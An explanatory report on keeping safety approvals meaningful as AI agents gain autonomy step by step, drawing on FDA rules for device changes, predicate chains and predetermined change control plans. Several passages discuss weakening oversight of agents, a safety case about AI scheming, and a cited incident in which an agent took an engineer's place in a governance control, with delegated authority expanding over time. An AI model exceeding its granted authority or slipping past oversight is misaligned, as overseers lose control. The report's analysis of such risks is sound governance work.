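# Cumulative change tracking and predetermined change plans as controls on stepwise increases in AI agent autonomy

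## Why can small increases in an AI agent's autonomy escape safety review?

Cumulative change tracking and predetermined change plans are two ways to keep a safety approval meaningful while the approved product keeps changing. Cumulative change tracking compares each new version with the version that reviewers approved, so that small differences add up. Under a predetermined change plan, reviewers approve certain future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Both methods are set out most fully in US medical device regulation. They are relevant to AI because companies now let AI systems act in the world with some human checking, and can remove that checking a little at a time.

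### Agents, autonomy and approvals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into real actions. The harness can also hold an action back until a person approves it, so a company can remove that approval step without changing the model.

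Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and with what consequences, without a person approving or checking it. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), citing the OECD, similarly defines it as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. Autonomy differs from capability, since an organization can require approval for everything a very capable agent does and let a mediocre one run unattended. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes capping it at the level of accountability an organization is prepared to accept.

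An autonomy step is one deliberate change that widens what an agent may do without a person, such as removing an approval or raising a spending limit. Developers can have good reasons to take one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "graduated autonomy", in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. There is also a safety argument for relaxing them. Reid and colleagues point out that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules so that people can attend to the rest.

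A safety approval is a decision, by a regulator or a company's own risk staff, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. For an agent, that decision may depend as much on the people around the software as on the software. For example, Google DeepMind's "scheming inability" safety case assumed that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting; scheming means covertly pursuing aims of its own.) *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the counter-argument that nobody had demonstrated this. Commercial incentives favor lighter oversight, trust grows with use, and a company may relax permission gates for speed. The review offers these as reasons to expect oversight to weaken, not as evidence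 that it has weakened at DeepMind. It also cites the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital incident as failures that involved accepted operational changes or weak oversight, with no skilled employee acting covertly.

The initial approval process adds to the pressure to loosen controls. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do, and no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that companies usually respond by constraining the agent tightly enough to fit a traditional assessment, which also limits its uses. The approval therefore covers a confined, closely watched agent, and much of the commercial value comes from loosening those constraints afterwards.

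### Eight small steps

Take an imaginary company that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Its risk staff approve an agent that reads each invoice, matches it to an order and drafts the payment. A clerk then opens the invoice, checks it and releases the money. The approval rests on four assumptions about oversight:

- a clerk sees every invoice before money moves;
- only people decide which suppliers are on the register and which bank accounts they use;
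- the agent's mistakes cost little to undo, because the clerk can delete a bad draft;
- an error comes to light within a day.

Over two years, say, the company takes the steps below. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What the company changes | Why it looks minor beside the version before | Payments a clerk releases, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | The agent drafts; the clerk checks each invoice and releases each payment | | 1,000 |
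| 1 | The clerk releases the day's drafts together, from a summary list | Same clerk, same drafts | 1,000 |
| 2 | The agent pays recurring bills of up to $200; the clerk reads a list of them the next morning | Small, predictable sums | 850 |
| 3 | The agent pays any invoice of up to $500 from suppliers of at least a year's standing | The recurring bills caused no trouble | 650 |
| 4 | The limit for those suppliers rises to $2,000 | Same suppliers, same morning list | 450 |
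| 5 | The agent pays every supplier on the register, up to $2,000 | The limit stays put, and people still control the register | 230 |
| 6 | The agent adds suppliers to the register and updates their bank details | Data entry; no payment rule changes | 230 |
| 7 | The limit rises to $20,000 | Only a fifth of invoices fall in the new range | 30 |
| 8 | The clerk reads a sample of 20 payments a month in place of the morning list | Months of lists turned up almost nothing | 30 |

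A sensible manager could defend any single line of this table, but together the changes remove almost all of the oversight that the risk staff assumed. The clerk releases only 30 of every 1,000 payments, working from a summary without opening the invoices. The agent makes the other 970 alone and controls the register. Its mistakes now result in bank transfers, and an error may go unnoticed for a month or permanently. The sample covers 20 of those 970 payments, or about 2%, so a single false payment has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of appearing in it.

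Some of the loss is hard to see because it results from several steps combined. Reid and colleagues include separation of duties among the controls that organizations already know from managing people. Under this rule, no single actor should be able both to initiate and to approve a consequential action. Nobody at the company proposed abolishing the rule, but it was removed for small bills at step 2, for the choice of payee at step 6 and for sums large enough to hurt the company at step 7. Reviewed separately, step 6 looks like data entry and step 7 like a higher limit, but together they allow the agent to enter a new supplier, accept its invoice and send it $20,000 before anyone checks.

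Step 2 is also a bigger change than the size of the payments suggests. When the company removed the clerk's release, the agent went from writing drafts, which are easy to delete, to completing transfers, which are hard to recall. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the design of an agent's autonomy determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether the action can be undone depends on the action itself.

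Step 1 removes no approval on paper, and the payment log still carries the clerk's name, but the person named in a record may not have made the decision. In one incident in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, an agent had taken over an engineer's place in a governance process, and someone who was no longer making the decision satisfied a control that required a second person. The taxonomy also describes "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions granted for one purpose gradually stretch to broader activities. It makes control depend partly on whether an authorization expires or someone reconsiders it when the agent enters a new context, and nobody reconsiders it in the invoice example.

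The evidence for each step is also weaker than it looks. The company raises the agent's limits because the record so far is good, but it gathered that record under the safeguards it is about to remove. Accurate drafts that a clerk checks are some evidence of how well the agent reads invoices, but they reveal much less about what will happen once a fraudster learns that nobody checks changes of bank details. And if the clerk had been skimming the morning list, finding no problems in it is a poor reason to stop reading it.

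### What to compare, and when to review

Suppose any change that takes the clerk out of more than 250 payments per 1,000 must go back to the company's risk staff. Whether a change exceeds that limit depends on which earlier version it is compared with.

In last-version comparison, the company judges each change only against the version in use just before it. The largest single drop in the table is 220, at step 5, so the rule never applies and the risk staff never see the agent again. With a fixed baseline, the company compares every later version with the approved version until the reviewers give a new approval. Compared with that baseline, the clerk has lost 150 payments after step 2 and 350 after step 3, so the third step goes to review, although it is smaller than some later steps. The total difference from the baseline is the cumulative change, and it can stay below the threshold only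 if the company stops increasing the agent's autonomy or reduces it.

The risk staff might well approve step 3, and the version they reviewed would then become the new baseline. The review lets them see the total change since the previous baseline while the clerk still releases most payments and the changes are easy to reverse.

But a fixed baseline catches cumulative change only in what the company measures. Steps 1, 6 and 8 leave the number of released payments unchanged, so a company tracking only that number would let the agent take over the bank details under either comparison. The unit also matters. Step 7 affects only 200 invoices per 1,000, but if those average $7,000, it hands the agent $1.4 million a month, while all the earlier steps together handed over at most $970,000. A rule for agents would need an agreed measure of autonomy, and finding one is a separate problem.

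If reviewers only compare each change with a fixed baseline, they see it when the company is ready to make it and may not know what changes will follow. Under advance approval, the company could have told its risk staff at the outset that it hoped to let the agent pay recurring bills, and later known suppliers up to $2,000, provided that the error rate in the preceding three months stayed below a stated figure. The risk staff could have accepted that plan and ruled out agent control of the register. The error limit is an acceptance criterion, a result that a changed system must achieve before the change takes effect. The company could then take the agreed steps without asking again, but anything else would need a fresh review. However, reviewers must judge a change before most of the evidence about it exists.

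The two methods complement each other. A plan defines which steps a company may take, and a fixed baseline shows how far all its steps, planned or not, have moved the agent from the version that reviewers examined.

### Why medical devices are the main source

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and three of its routes to market are relevant here. Most moderate-risk devices need a 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most stringent route, applies to devices that support or sustain life or carry comparable risks. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A new type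 of device with low or moderate risk may have no predicate. Its manufacturer can use the route described in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, and if the request succeeds, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* also lists several more specialized routes.

Device law is useful here because it has written rules for both tools. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) covers the fixed baseline. A manufacturer may make a number of changes without a new submission, but each time it should compare the modified device with the "original device", normally the one in its most recently cleared 510(k). It should submit again when the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the regulatory threshold. The manufacturer initially makes that judgment itself, much as the company with the invoice agent would.

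In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorizes with the device, and needs no new submission for changes consistent with that plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) adapts this approach to devices that use AI and covers all three marketing submission routes.

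These rules were made for medical devices and do not govern AI agents in general. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* defines a device, roughly, as a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. An agent that pays invoices does not meet this definition, even if a hospital uses it. The FDA's *Step 2* explains that the statute excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including software that processes financial records and billing information. The FDA also lists apps for medical business accounting as examples of products that are not devices.

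## How does the FDA count small changes to a device, and does its baseline stay fixed?

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), a manufacturer whose device reached the market through a 510(k) must file a new 510(k) with the FDA before significantly changing the device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example through a new material or energy source. A major change in intended use, meaning the device's general purpose, is also significant.

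The word "could" means that a manufacturer must file if its own analysis shows that a change could have a significant effect, even when every test of the changed device goes well. Improvements count as well as harms. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company thickens the wire of a biliary stent, a tube that holds a bile duct open, so that fewer stents will fracture. The company probably has to file, because the thickness of the wire is critical to how the stent performs.

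The paragraph refers to "a change or modification" and contains no number or mention of changes adding up. A manufacturer could read this as meaning one change at a time, in which case a hundred harmless changes would never amount to a significant one. The FDA rejects that reading in its guidance, but guidance is only the agency's interpretation, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the regulation.

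### The "original device"

The FDA circulated a first draft of the guidance in April 1994, received more than 60 comments, wrote a second draft in August 1995 and published the final version on January 10, 1997. In the covering memorandum to the FDA's reviewers, Susan Alpert, head of its Office of Device Evaluation, wrote that a company had to file again only when a single change, or "the sum of the incremental changes", crossed the threshold. After each change, the company was to compare the device with the most recently cleared version.

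The 1997 text was not entirely consistent about this. In one passage, the FDA asked for a comparison with the last cleared device "collectively with" the version then on sale, including its uncleared modifications, which could let the baseline move toward the current version. The FDA also told manufacturers to assess each type of change separately but did not tell them to assess simultaneous changes together.

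The FDA clarified both points in October 2017, but said it intended no significant change in policy. Manufacturers should now assess simultaneous changes both separately and "in aggregate". For changes made over time, the only baseline is the last cleared version, called the "original device". If the company has no 510(k) clearance for the device, the baseline is the version that received De Novo authorization, or the one on sale before May 28, 1976, when the modern device law took effect.

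The manufacturer compares the changed device with the original to see whether it has any new risk or an existing risk that has changed significantly. A risk is new if it comes from a hazard that the original device did not have and would be unacceptable without safeguards, so a hazard introduced three changes ago still counts as new. An existing risk has changed significantly if its score, acceptability category or duration has changed. If the manufacturer finds neither, it repeats the kinds of tests it ran on the original design and reassesses the risks if a result is unexpected.

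But manufacturers define those scores and categories themselves, so each partly sets its own threshold. A risk could grow for years within a band labeled "tolerable" before reaching the next one.

To assess what Alpert calls "the sum" of the changes, the manufacturer compares the proposed device with the original and doesn't have to add up the individual changes. Two changes that undo each other therefore leave nothing to report. The comparison should also reveal a danger that arises only when two changes are combined, provided the assessor thinks to look at the combination.

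Software has a companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which repeats these rules almost word for word. It adds that a single altered line of code may not count as a change to the device. The hypothetical examples show that the size of a change matters less than what the change touches:

- A laboratory analyzer that processes samples 20% faster needs a new 510(k) if the gain comes from shortening a chemical reaction. A 5% gain from moving samples to the instrument more quickly probably does not.
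- A surgical robot halts if its position sensors disagree. If the company lets the instrument tip move further before the robot stops, it must file, although its own analysis finds the new limit safe. If it improves the calculation and keeps the old limit, the change does not trip that part of the test.
- Laboratory staff check by hand for results attached to invalid sample numbers. If software takes over the check and blocks those results automatically, the company must file, because a failure could lose a patient's results or replace them with incorrect ones.

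The last example resembles a step up in an AI agent's autonomy. The company regards the automation as a design improvement, but the FDA still expects to review it because a person used to perform the check.

### Five changes to a blood test

An imaginary blood test for newborn babies measures bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. Doctors start treatment above a certain level, so an error does most harm near that level. In the company's risk file, an average error of 4% near that level is enough to change which babies receive treatment. The five changes below resemble ones that the FDA treats as minor or routine in its two guidance documents. The percentages are invented and small enough to pass unnoticed in everyday use.

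| Change | Drop in the reading compared with the version before | Drop compared with the cleared version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buffer solution from a new vendor | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2. Freeze-dried reagent in place of liquid | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 3. New reagent container with a longer shelf life | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4. Faster delivery of samples to the instrument | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 5. New batch of the same enzyme | 0.9% | 4.2% |

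If the company compares each version with the one before it, no change uses more than a quarter of the 4% limit, and the company never files. If it compares each version with the original device instead, the fifth change, the new enzyme batch, takes the test over the limit. If that batch had come first, the company would have documented it without filing. The order of the changes determines which one prompts the review, but the device under review contains all five.

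While it waits, the company may keep selling the version with four changes, but not the version with five until the FDA clears it. It could also recalibrate the test so that it reads correctly again, since the FDA says that a software change made solely to restore the cleared specification probably needs no new 510(k). That correction would look like the largest change in the series if it were compared with the last version, but comparing it with the original device shows that it returns the test to where it started.

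The example is easy because all five changes affect the same number. Real changes affect different things. A new container might let in light, and faster delivery might leave less time for a sample to settle. The company has to judge whether the two together create a hazard that neither creates alone. The FDA offers flowcharts and worked cases for this, but no formula for combining the effects of different kinds of changes.

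### What the company files and what the FDA sees

A manufacturer that decides it need not submit a new 510(k) writes a "letter to file", which it keeps in its own records. The FDA says the letter should describe the change and the reason for it, compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, and explain the conclusion well enough for an outsider to follow. A flowchart with "yes" and "no" ticked is not enough.

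The FDA supplies two model letters that together show how the baseline stays fixed and how it moves. One is for a cannula, a tube used in heart-lung bypass surgery. The FDA cleared it under a number beginning K10, and the company rearranged its labels in 2012 without filing. In January 2020, the company assessed another change because its supplier had stopped making the coated guidewire that came with the tube. The assessor listed both the old label change and the missing coating, since both were differences from the cleared version. Removing the coating also made the wire slightly thinner, which the assessor considered separately. The company had previously sold a similar product with an uncoated wire, and it concluded that a letter to file was enough.

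The other letter concerns a set of plates and screws for treating headaches. The FDA cleared the original set, then a version with updated plates, then one with updated screws. A new owner wants to put its own name on the label. Its assessor compares the device only with the most recent of the three clearances, so the new plates and screws no longer count as changes.

A company does not notify the FDA when it writes a letter to file, but an investigator can ask for the records later, and the company must produce them. Since February 2, 2026, the duty to keep these records has come from a revised quality regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to the old rules. The agency can also disagree with the company's decision. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory advises in *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing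 Devices* that the FDA makes the final decision and that a careful memo at least demonstrates good faith.

When a company files a new 510(k), it should describe the change that triggered the filing and any earlier, unreported changes of a kind that the first 510(k) would have covered. For example, it should include a reworded warning, because a 510(k) normally lists the warnings, but not a different resistor on a circuit board. The level of detail in the first submission therefore limits what reviewers later learn about cumulative change, and a company whose changes never trigger a new 510(k) never has to make this disclosure.

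The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that a company cannot amend or supplement an existing 510(k), so there is no step between a letter to file and a new submission. The company can sometimes use a shorter form, the Special 510(k), if the change doesn't change the device's intended use or fundamental technology.

This arrangement saves reviewers from examining every new label, but the most relevant evidence, the letters to file, does not appear in the FDA's public database of clearances. Outside researchers cannot use that database to count the letters or check how often companies judge the cumulative effect correctly, so the studies below deal with changes that did reach the FDA.

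### When the baseline moves

The baseline stays fixed only until the next clearance. If the FDA clears the bilirubin test that reads 4.2% low, that version becomes the new baseline, and further changes can lower the readings by almost another 4% before the company must file again. After two such rounds, the test could read more than 8% low even though the company followed the rule throughout.

The review at each clearance is the safeguard against this, because reviewers can see the whole 4.2% and refuse it. The company compares the device with its own last cleared version to decide whether to file. The reviewers then decide whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, and the FDA made clear in 1997 that this comparison device could be a competitor's product. But neither comparison has to go back to the first version in the series.

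A cleared device can serve as a predicate for later devices, so the chain can run through many products and companies. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how a series of slightly different devices, each cleared based on earlier ones, can end in a product that does not resemble the first. They call this predicate creep. Statisticians who simulate such chains call a gradual loss of performance along them bio-creep. Congress guarded against one form of the problem by restricting which version of a device with a PCCP can serve as a predicate.

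### What researchers found in the chains

The best-known case is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

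Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used the FDA's database and documents from its Freedom of Information Office to trace the predicates of the ASR XL. They found 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 different cup components. They concluded, as quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), that the chain led back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

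The case is weaker evidence of gradual decline than a reader might infer from the number 95. The earliest devices in the chain were already poor, so the later ones had little quality to lose. The ASR XL also introduced an important novelty in a single step. Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each had a precedent in some predicate, but no earlier device had combined them. The researchers call this a "split predicate". The invoice agent's control of the supplier register and its $20,000 limit were likewise each defensible alone but dangerous together. The researchers also chose a device that was known to have failed, so the case cannot show how often long chains end in failure.

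Other studies show that long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but when the researchers traced each predicate back through its own predicates, they found that the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. These are undercounts, because the researchers could not identify the predicates in 128 cases.

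Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for a quicker way to spot creep than comparing the engineering of every ancestor. The FDA gives each device a product code that reflects its technology and intended use, so a new code in the chain may mark a significant departure. They tried this on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, and found that its chain contained 50 unique devices under 15 product codes. Only 17 carry the code for computer-controlled surgical instruments. The others include laparoscopes, ultrasonic shears and a 1981 unit for freezing tissue. The pattern suggests that a large advance can pass through the 510(k) route when a company combines parts that reviewers already know.

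A change of code is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that safety fell. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say that laboratory and other non-clinical testing controls small-scale creep effectively in most cases, but they worry that outsiders often cannot see the tests. They cite an earlier study of robotic surgery systems in which only 7.3% of clearances provided clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data. They also cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled device as a predicate.

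The function of AI software can change along a chain of predicates. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device without AI. The AI's task changed often along the chain, especially in radiology, which they consider a safety concern. They also found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. This is somewhat reassuring, but a recall depends on somebody noticing a fault, and a modest loss of accuracy in image-reading software could be hard to notice.

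A more recent study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), covers the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k)s in 2024. They relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 50 (about 35%) had no AI. Four-fifths of the new devices cited a single predicate, which avoids the problem of split predicates. But 137 of the 141 predicates had also gone through the 510(k) process, so nearly every baseline was a device that the FDA had judged by its similarity to another one. The baseline can also change quickly. Fourteen predicates supported more than one of the 2024 devices, and the median time between their own clearance and their reuse was 1.4 years.

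### Supplements to approved devices

The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and their manufacturers report later changes to the FDA as supplements to the original approval. Reviewers therefore see many changes that would stay in a company's files under the 510(k) system. Premarket approval is also more demanding than 510(k) clearance, although it does not always involve randomized trials (UCSF, 2013).

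Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted every approval of a pacemaker, implantable defibrillator or similar device from 1979 through 2012. They found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. An approval typically stayed in use for 15 years through successive supplements. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design, an average of about 28 per original approval.

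New clinical data were much rarer. The researchers examined 64 supplements that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012 through its 180-day process, which often handles significant design changes, and found that 15 (23%) included such data. A doctor implanting a recent model might therefore be relying on trials of a much older one. Rome and colleagues conclude that monitoring after approval has to be rigorous, but they counted regulatory decisions and did not measure whether later models were less safe.

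*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found the same pattern beyond cardiology. The 373 devices first approved between 2008 and 2019 had 10,776 supplements, including 307 for one cardiovascular device. About two-thirds of all the supplements were the type of notice used for manufacturing changes. Only 132, or 1.2%, were "panel-track" supplements, which are meant for major changes that need substantial clinical data.

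*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports an association between supplements and a 30% higher risk of a recall. Accumulated changes could explain this, but so could several other factors. Complicated devices probably need more supplements and also fail in more ways, and a company may file a supplement because it has already found a fault. The association is a reason to watch heavily modified devices, but it does not establish that the modifications caused the recalls.

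Even when a manufacturer reports every change, an FDA reviewer may examine each supplement carefully and still consider only the latest change rather than the total. The supplement counts do not show how often reviewers compared a device with the version that patients used in the original trials.

### The FDA's reply

The FDA defends the flexibility of the 510(k) rule on the grounds that reviewing every change would slow useful improvements, and that the quality system manufacturers must operate already gives reasonable assurance for minor changes. Companies modify devices constantly, often because a supplier has dropped a part, and a new 510(k) for each modification would overwhelm the reviewers. This is a good argument for letting companies handle small changes themselves, but a weaker one for letting the baseline reset, because a company could keep one older reference version for comparison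 without sending anything more to the FDA.

The FDA has said that the law limits its power to reject bad predicates. RAPS quotes Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device center, as saying in 2012 that the center had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered the older device off the market. A company could therefore still use a hip implant as a predicate after its maker had voluntarily withdrawn it. Shuren wanted Congress to change this. The FDA addressed the hip implants separately in 2016 by requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal designs.

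The agency has since tried to influence which predicates companies choose. In draft guidance from September 2023, it recommended choosing predicates that it had cleared using well-established test methods, that continued to perform as expected, and that had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) recommends that manufacturers consult the FDA early when the right predicate is unclear, because the predicate determines what evidence of safety and effectiveness the new device has to match.

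These measures make it less likely that a device will inherit a known fault. They do less to prevent slow decline, because a predicate can have a clean record and still be slightly worse than the one before it. To detect this decline, someone would have to compare the newest device with a much earlier version as well as its immediate predicate, and the 510(k) rules do not require that comparison.

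## What does a predetermined change control plan authorize?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without a new FDA submission for each one, so it is useful only for changes important enough to otherwise require a submission. A change may take effect only if the changed device passes tests that the FDA accepted beforehand.

### From discussion paper to guidance

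The FDA proposed the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper on AI software. Developers can keep improving such software by retraining it, but the FDA's rules assumed a device would stay largely the same once on sale. Congress gave the idea a legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. The section applies to devices with or without AI.

Section 515C (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*) requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot market an unfinished device by promising to fix it later. A device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may, but need not, require suitable labeling, performance requirements, and notice if the device does not work as intended.

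The FDA published draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version on December 4, 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the two versions similar in their rules for which changes qualify and what a plan must contain. The most noticeable difference was the title, which was broadened from machine learning to AI in general. The FDA also clarified its advice on labeling, public summaries and monitoring after release. RAPS (2024) reported that the final version added a section on version control.

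The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, but seems to have changed little of substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the August version and matches the December text on the parts of a plan, the decision flowchart and the six worked examples, including the page numbers. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) treats the December text as an initial version that the FDA then finalized, but the agency had already called it final.

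The August 2025 guidance was still current in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a companion document for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), as a draft. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalizing it among the 2026 priorities of the FDA's device center.

The guidance is only advice, but a plan binds the manufacturer once the FDA authorizes it. The agency treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, like its sensors or software.

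### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor for intensive care. Its AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The plan's first part, the Description of Modifications, would name this retraining, give the reason for it and specify how the retrained monitor should perform. It would also state how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the alarm model" would presumably be too vague, since no test could show that the company had made only that change.

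The second part, the Modification Protocol, covers how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- data management, including how the company will collect records from representative patients and keep the test records away from the developers;
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what will trigger an update;
- performance evaluation, with the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria;
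- update procedures, including installation, notices to users and monitoring.

A table links each planned change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

The evaluation has to cover performance that the company did not mean to change, because retraining a model to ignore false alarms could also make it miss real emergencies. The FDA recommends comparing each newly modified device with both the original, unmodified device and the last modified version. The original provides a fixed baseline, and the comparison with the last version helps identify which update reduced performance.

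The protocol must also state what happens when a change fails testing. If the company cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not implement the change. It may rerun the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupted, but it also gives a company with a disappointing result a reason to look for an outside cause. Developers can also gradually learn what a test contains if they use the same test records repeatedly, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

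In the third part, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change. It discusses the benefits and risks, including bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the planned tests will control those risks and how one change affects another. It must also "describe the cumulative impact of implementing all modifications."

The plan therefore shows reviewers the cumulative change from the start. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so it is a forecast. As with letters to file, the FDA supplies no formula for combining the effects and sets no general limit on the total. The manufacturer measures the effects later, under the protocol, by testing the whole device after each change and also testing the planned changes in aggregate.

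One practical reason to keep plans short is that forecasting gets harder as the list of planned changes grows, because a company may implement some changes and leave others out. Three planned changes can produce seven different modified devices, and six can produce 63, even ignoring the order in which the company makes them.

### Testing the patient monitor

The FDA describes the aim of the retraining as fewer false alarms "while maintaining or increasing sensitivity", which is the share of unstable patients for whom the alarm sounds. The acceptance criterion is a little looser. The false-alarm rate must improve significantly, but sensitivity may fall by no more than the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "not worse" than the original device.

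The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose the original monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is two percentage points. The original would detect 900 out of 1,000 episodes of instability, and a retrained version could miss another 20 and still be acceptable. Fewer false alarms may well be worth the extra missed episodes, since staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. The FDA's reviewers make this judgment when they authorize the plan.

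A test gives only an estimate of sensitivity, so the company also has to allow for chance. Say it runs both versions on recordings of 2,000 episodes, and the retrained one detects 0.6 points fewer. If the plausible range for the true difference runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5, even the largest plausible loss is within the margin, so the retrained version passes. With only 500 episodes, the same 0.6-point loss might have a range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.5. The retrained version would then fail, because the test could not rule out a loss larger than the margin.

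Because the company measures the margin from the original device, 88% is the lowest acceptable sensitivity for every update under the plan. If the first update actually lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points, to 88.5%, all later updates combined can lower it by only another half point. If the FDA had let the company measure the margin from the last version, a second update could have lowered sensitivity to 86.5% and a third to 84.5%.

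A plan can permit a loss in performance, but it doesn't have to. In the FDA's example of software that highlights abnormalities in shoulder ultrasounds, a retrained model must be significantly better at both finding abnormalities and avoiding false findings, so the company can't improve one by worsening the other. In another FDA example, a company may speed up the detection of possible cancers even if accuracy falls, as long as it stays above a preset level.

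One company has described updating its product Fibresolve under a predetermined change control plan. Fibresolve helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly identifies). The company kept each patient's data from appearing in both the training and test sets. It also checked that the new version was not worse than the prior one for subgroups of patients. The overall targets stay the same however many updates follow, but the subgroup check would offer less protection over a long series if the company always compared each new version with the one before it.

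### Following a change through the decision flow

When a change is ready, the manufacturer first asks whether the plan specifies it and then whether the company followed the protocol. The table applies those questions to the patient monitor. The first and fourth cases come from the FDA, and the others illustrate its rules.

| Change to the monitor | In the plan? | Protocol followed? | Consequence |
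|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin | Yes | Yes | The company installs the update and documents it, with no new submission |
| The company retrains the model but judges its answers against a different medical standard from the planned one | Yes | No | The company very likely needs a new submission |
| Sensitivity falls too far | Yes | Yes, but the model fails | The company records the failure and does not install the update |
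| The retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the company wants to advertise this | No | Not applicable | The company needs a new submission |
| The company changes the color of a menu | No | Not applicable | The ordinary rules apply, and a letter to file is probably enough |

The second case resembles the FDA's ventilator example, in which a company made a planned change but could not use the planned reference standard. A good result on a substitute test does not solve the problem, because reviewers agreed to rely on a particular test and have not seen the one the company used instead.

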